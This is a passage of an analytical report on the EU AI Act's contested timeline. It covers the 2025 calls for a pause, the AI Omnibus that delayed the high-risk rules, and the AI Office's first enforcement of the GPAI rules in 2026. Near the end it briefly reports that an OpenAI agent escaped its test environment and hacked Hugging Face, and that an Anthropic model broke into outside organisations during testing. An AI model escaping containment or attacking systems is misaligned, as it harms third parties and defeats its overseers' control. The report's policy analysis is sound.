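On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts, most of them academics, wrote to Virkkunen, Séjourné and Dombrovskis to oppose any attempt to delay or reopen the Act. The signatories included Amnesty International, the consumer group BEUC and the digital rights network EDRi. Regnier had ruled out a pause five days earlier, but they evidently did not think the matter was closed, and they were particularly worried about the coming omnibus. The full text is in the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025).

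Their main evidence was the sustainability package, which Poland had used as a model for postponing technology laws but the signatories saw as a warning. They said the Commission had presented the package as simplification and then greatly weakened the laws, and that the European Ombudsman was investigating how the proposals had been prepared. They wanted an impact assessment and a public consultation before any change to the AI Act. This was a serious objection to the CEOs' request, because the CEOs wanted the two-year pause partly to change the Act.

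The signatories' argument was weaker when they blamed industry for the late standards. They cited criticism that companies have too much influence over the standards process, but that influence does not prove companies caused the delay. The experts writing the standards are also volunteers who must reach consensus, which is slow in any case.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, signed the letter and had already criticised the idea of a pause. Its researcher Bram Vranken said a delay would serve companies that wanted less regulation in general. He accused the Commission of a "misguided obsession with competitiveness and deregulation", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

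Caroli and Uuk argued more narrowly about the GPAI rules, saying that the binding duties were in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, not in the Code, and that companies had known the text and the date since mid-2024. Many leading developers had already published safety frameworks, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched best practice. Both writers had a stake in the outcome. Caroli had worked on the Act as an adviser to Benifei, and Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, had taken part in drafting the Code.

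Their argument works well for the largest developers, which had the staff to follow the drafting and already followed much of the safety chapter. It is weaker for a company fine-tuning someone else's model. Article 53 listed providers' obligations, but such a company had to wait for the July guidelines to learn how the Commission would decide whether it was a provider.

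## Did the Commission's answer hold after July 2025?

The Commission stood by its refusal to pause the AI Act for general-purpose AI models but abandoned it for high-risk systems. The rules for general-purpose models applied on 2 August 2025 as planned, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The law delaying them took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those rules were due to apply.

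### The decision promised for August

Virkkunen had promised a decision on the high-risk rules by the end of August 2025, but the deadline passed without one. By late September, the Commission was considering whether to propose a "stop the clock" mechanism in November or December, according to *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

The companies had meanwhile gained an influential ally in Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote the EU's 2024 report on competitiveness. He called for a pause on 16 September in a speech, *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025). He said that the Act's first rules had caused no major complications and that the Code and the Commission's guidelines had "clarified responsibilities". Unlike the CEOs, who also wanted the GPAI rules paused, he wanted to pause only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand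 the drawbacks". But he gave no end date, so companies could not plan around the pause he proposed.

Six days later, Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, told the European Parliament's civil liberties committee, "There is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act," as quoted by Kroet in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. Asked whether that also ruled out a partial pause, he said only that the Commission wanted to help companies and make the rules work in practice. IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting* reported his answer alongside a Politico report that the Commission was weighing a pause of six or 12 months for high-risk uses. Volman's wording was compatible with such a pause, since delaying one part of the Act isn't an overall moratorium.

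Bertuzzi reported on 23 September that Virkkunen herself opposed a delay. But she also said that the standards had to be ready in time and national authorities in place. In June she had refused to rule out a postponement if the standards were late, so she was now firmer about the dates but still attached the same condition. The standards bodies could not meet it, since even their October emergency plan would deliver the key standards only after the first high-risk rules were due to start.

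National governments disagreed about whether to pause the Act, as Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* reported. Denmark, which then held the Council presidency, asked the others in a note of 23 September whether the late standards justified a pause. Denmark itself thought they did. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said on 10 October, "It's our fault if we're not ready." Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported pausing parts of the Act, according to Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

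The same article cites a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, that talk of a pause was creating a "vicious circle" in which member states put off appointing their national authorities. The final law supports this concern, because its recitals list the late appointment of those authorities, which was due by August 2025, among the reasons for the delay.

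### The trigger proposed in November

On 19 November the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, part of the wider digital omnibus. Virkkunen said the change would provide legal certainty and repeated her July argument that companies needed a year with the finished standards.

The Commission did not simply propose later dates. It wanted to start the high-risk rules when the tools for complying with them were available:

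1. The Commission would assess whether there were "adequate" support measures. These could be harmonised standards, common specifications (technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself) or Commission guidelines.
2. If it found them adequate, it would adopt a decision confirming this. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III would start to apply about six months later.
3. If it made no such decision, the rules would apply anyway, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

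The Commission defended this design to member states on 15 December, in a presentation published in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It conceded that the Act's timeline "did not match the time required for the implementation processes". It had therefore tied the start of the rules to the tools and set latest possible start dates to give companies some predictability. The Commission argued that its decision would not amend or supplement the Act, because it would only confirm that the tools existed. It therefore saw no need for the usual procedures, which would have given Parliament or national governments a say.

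Member states had already said that the trigger lacked clear criteria, was unpredictable and did not involve national authorities enough, according to *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Even some governments that supported a pause asked what would happen if the tools were still missing on the new dates, or if the amendment did not pass before August 2026.

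The Commission had a partial answer to the first question. It was preparing guidelines to fill the gap until the standards arrived, and it noted that the standards were voluntary in any case, as Regnier had in spring 2025. It was less convincing on the criteria. It listed the kinds of tools that counted but did not explain how many would be enough. Its own guidelines counted, so it could apparently have triggered the rules with documents it had written itself.

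If the Commission had confirmed the tools in December 2026, the rules for listed uses would have started around June 2027, six months before the latest date. Companies would have had to prepare for the earlier date or risk planning for the later one. The proposal also guaranteed them only six months' notice, half the time Virkkunen thought they needed.

### Why Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates

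On 18 March 2026, two committees of the European Parliament adopted a position that rejected the trigger, by 101 votes to nine with eight abstentions. They turned the Commission's latest dates into fixed ones to ensure "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Arba Kokalari, who led the work for the internal market committee, said companies needed to know whether they were high-risk. Michael McNamara, her counterpart on the civil liberties committee, had warned in 2025 that a long delay would make the Act lose momentum. He welcomed the compromise, which also included a ban on "nudification" apps.

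Talks with the Council stalled for a time, but the two institutions reached a deal on 7 May that kept the fixed dates. In *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), the European Commission welcomed a "clear implementation timeline" and did not mention that the deal left out its trigger.

Dropping the trigger was probably a small loss, because the standards were so late that it could have brought the rules for listed uses forward by a few months at best. In exchange, every company got a definite date to plan around.

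A drawback of fixed dates is that the rules will start even if the tools are missing, as they would have under the original timetable. According to recital 40 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission should have the support measures in place "in due time", but the dates don't depend on that. If the standards bodies meet their target for the fourth quarter of 2026, companies will have roughly a year with the finished standards before December 2027, less the time the Commission takes to review them.

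The last steps were rushed. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and their presidents signed it on 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July. EU laws normally enter into force on the twentieth day after publication, which would have been 13 August. The old high-risk rules would then have applied for eleven days, so the institutions had the law enter into force on the third day instead.

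White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the AI Omnibus had already been separated from the rest of the digital omnibus to save time. But the Commission had put the new dates in the same proposal as disputed substantive changes, a combination it had avoided when it postponed the sustainability rules in 2025. Companies therefore spent the first half of 2026 preparing for a deadline they expected to be postponed but could not safely ignore.

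### What the companies got

The table compares the original dates with those the CEOs wanted and those now in the Act.

| Obligations | Original date | With a two-year pause | Date now in law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029, if the pause covered them | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
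| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028, if the pause covered them | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

The CEOs got two thirds of the delay they wanted for listed high-risk uses, half for products and none for GPAI models. The high-risk rules were delayed mainly because work on standards and guidance was slow, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026).

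The new dates also determine which systems are exempt from the high-risk rules. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation, a company that has sold one unit by then can keep selling others of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

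A hiring tool launched in autumn 2027 can therefore stay on sale without meeting the rules, as long as its developer makes no major changes to the design. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from its first day on the market. The exemption does little for a software company that keeps redesigning its product, and much more for a manufacturer that sells the same device for ten years.

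The CEOs had also wanted to use the pause to simplify the Act, and here too they got part of what they asked for. White & Case describes the main changes:

- AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer automatically counts as a "safety component", a category that can make a system high-risk, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
- Machinery moves out of the Act's full high-risk regime, and the Commission will write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery.
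- Where other product laws already offer equivalent protection, the Commission can limit the Act's duties.
- Small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business, get some of the relief that smaller firms already had.

Not all the changes favoured industry. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers with reasonable safeguards against such images are not in breach merely because their systems can produce them. The AI Office also gained wider powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI models, including the power to inspect the company's premises.

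### How lawyers and critics judged the result

Lawyers advising companies mostly valued the certainty. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) told clients to stop planning for several scenarios and work towards the final dates. White & Case also welcomed the extra time but cautioned that it "does not materially reduce the work required". European trade bodies had asked for a delay as fast as the one for the sustainability rules, but the delay they got took longer.

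The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thought the EU had mostly given itself more time. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act's real problems are in its design. The standards are supposed to work across fields as different as healthcare and law enforcement, so a standard that suits one may be almost meaningless in another. Few organisations are qualified to assess products under both the AI Act and other product laws. A company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing might still be waiting for it in 2027.

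She is right that a later date does not get the standards written, but the extra months help manufacturers that were waiting to read them, as long as the standards bodies roughly keep to their schedule. Her point about the shortage of assessors is harder to answer. The law lets some existing product assessors check high-risk AI systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026, but that period ends in January 2028, before the rules for AI in products start to apply.

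Raposo wanted a more thorough reform. The 43 organisations that wrote to Virkkunen in July 2025 had feared any reform, because they expected a delay to lead to weaker rules. The EU partly confirmed their fear by reopening the Act and narrowing some of its high-risk rules. But Parliament and the Council also added new prohibitions and rejected one of the Commission's larger cuts, which would have ended companies' binding duty to make sure their staff understood AI. The final text keeps a binding duty, though companies now have to support their staff's learning rather than guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

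The wider reform that the CEOs called a "decisive pivot" has not happened. When the AI Omnibus took effect, Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the rest of the package, including amendments to the data protection rules and to the Data Act, which the head of Siemens had criticised.

### Enforcement of the GPAI rules since August 2026

The one-year period in which providers of general-purpose AI could not be fined ended on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, require access to a model for testing, and order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

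The AI Office did not plan to use these powers immediately. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The Office was at least better prepared than a year earlier. It had filled its vacant post of lead scientific adviser with Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, and had a panel of 60 independent experts to draw on. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it also had a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on GPAI models and want to report the developer.

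The Commission took its first formal step within weeks. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed them in an interview and said that some providers had not received one because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The Commission did not name the recipients. Companies could less easily ignore these requests than any questions the AI Office had asked in the first year, because a false answer can now lead to a fine.

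Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. Both companies, which had signed the whole Code, voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name OpenAI or Anthropic.

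The AI Office would have had little to enforce under the pause the CEOs wanted, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks would not have applied until August 2027, a year after these incidents.

The duty is in force, but it isn't clear whether it covers the two incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and both incidents occurred during tests. Some lawyers think this puts them out of the Commission's reach. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Much may depend on whether the models were already on sale, since the exemption is much harder to invoke for a model that customers are using.

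Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which it could open that month or in January. The Commission would not confirm this. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.
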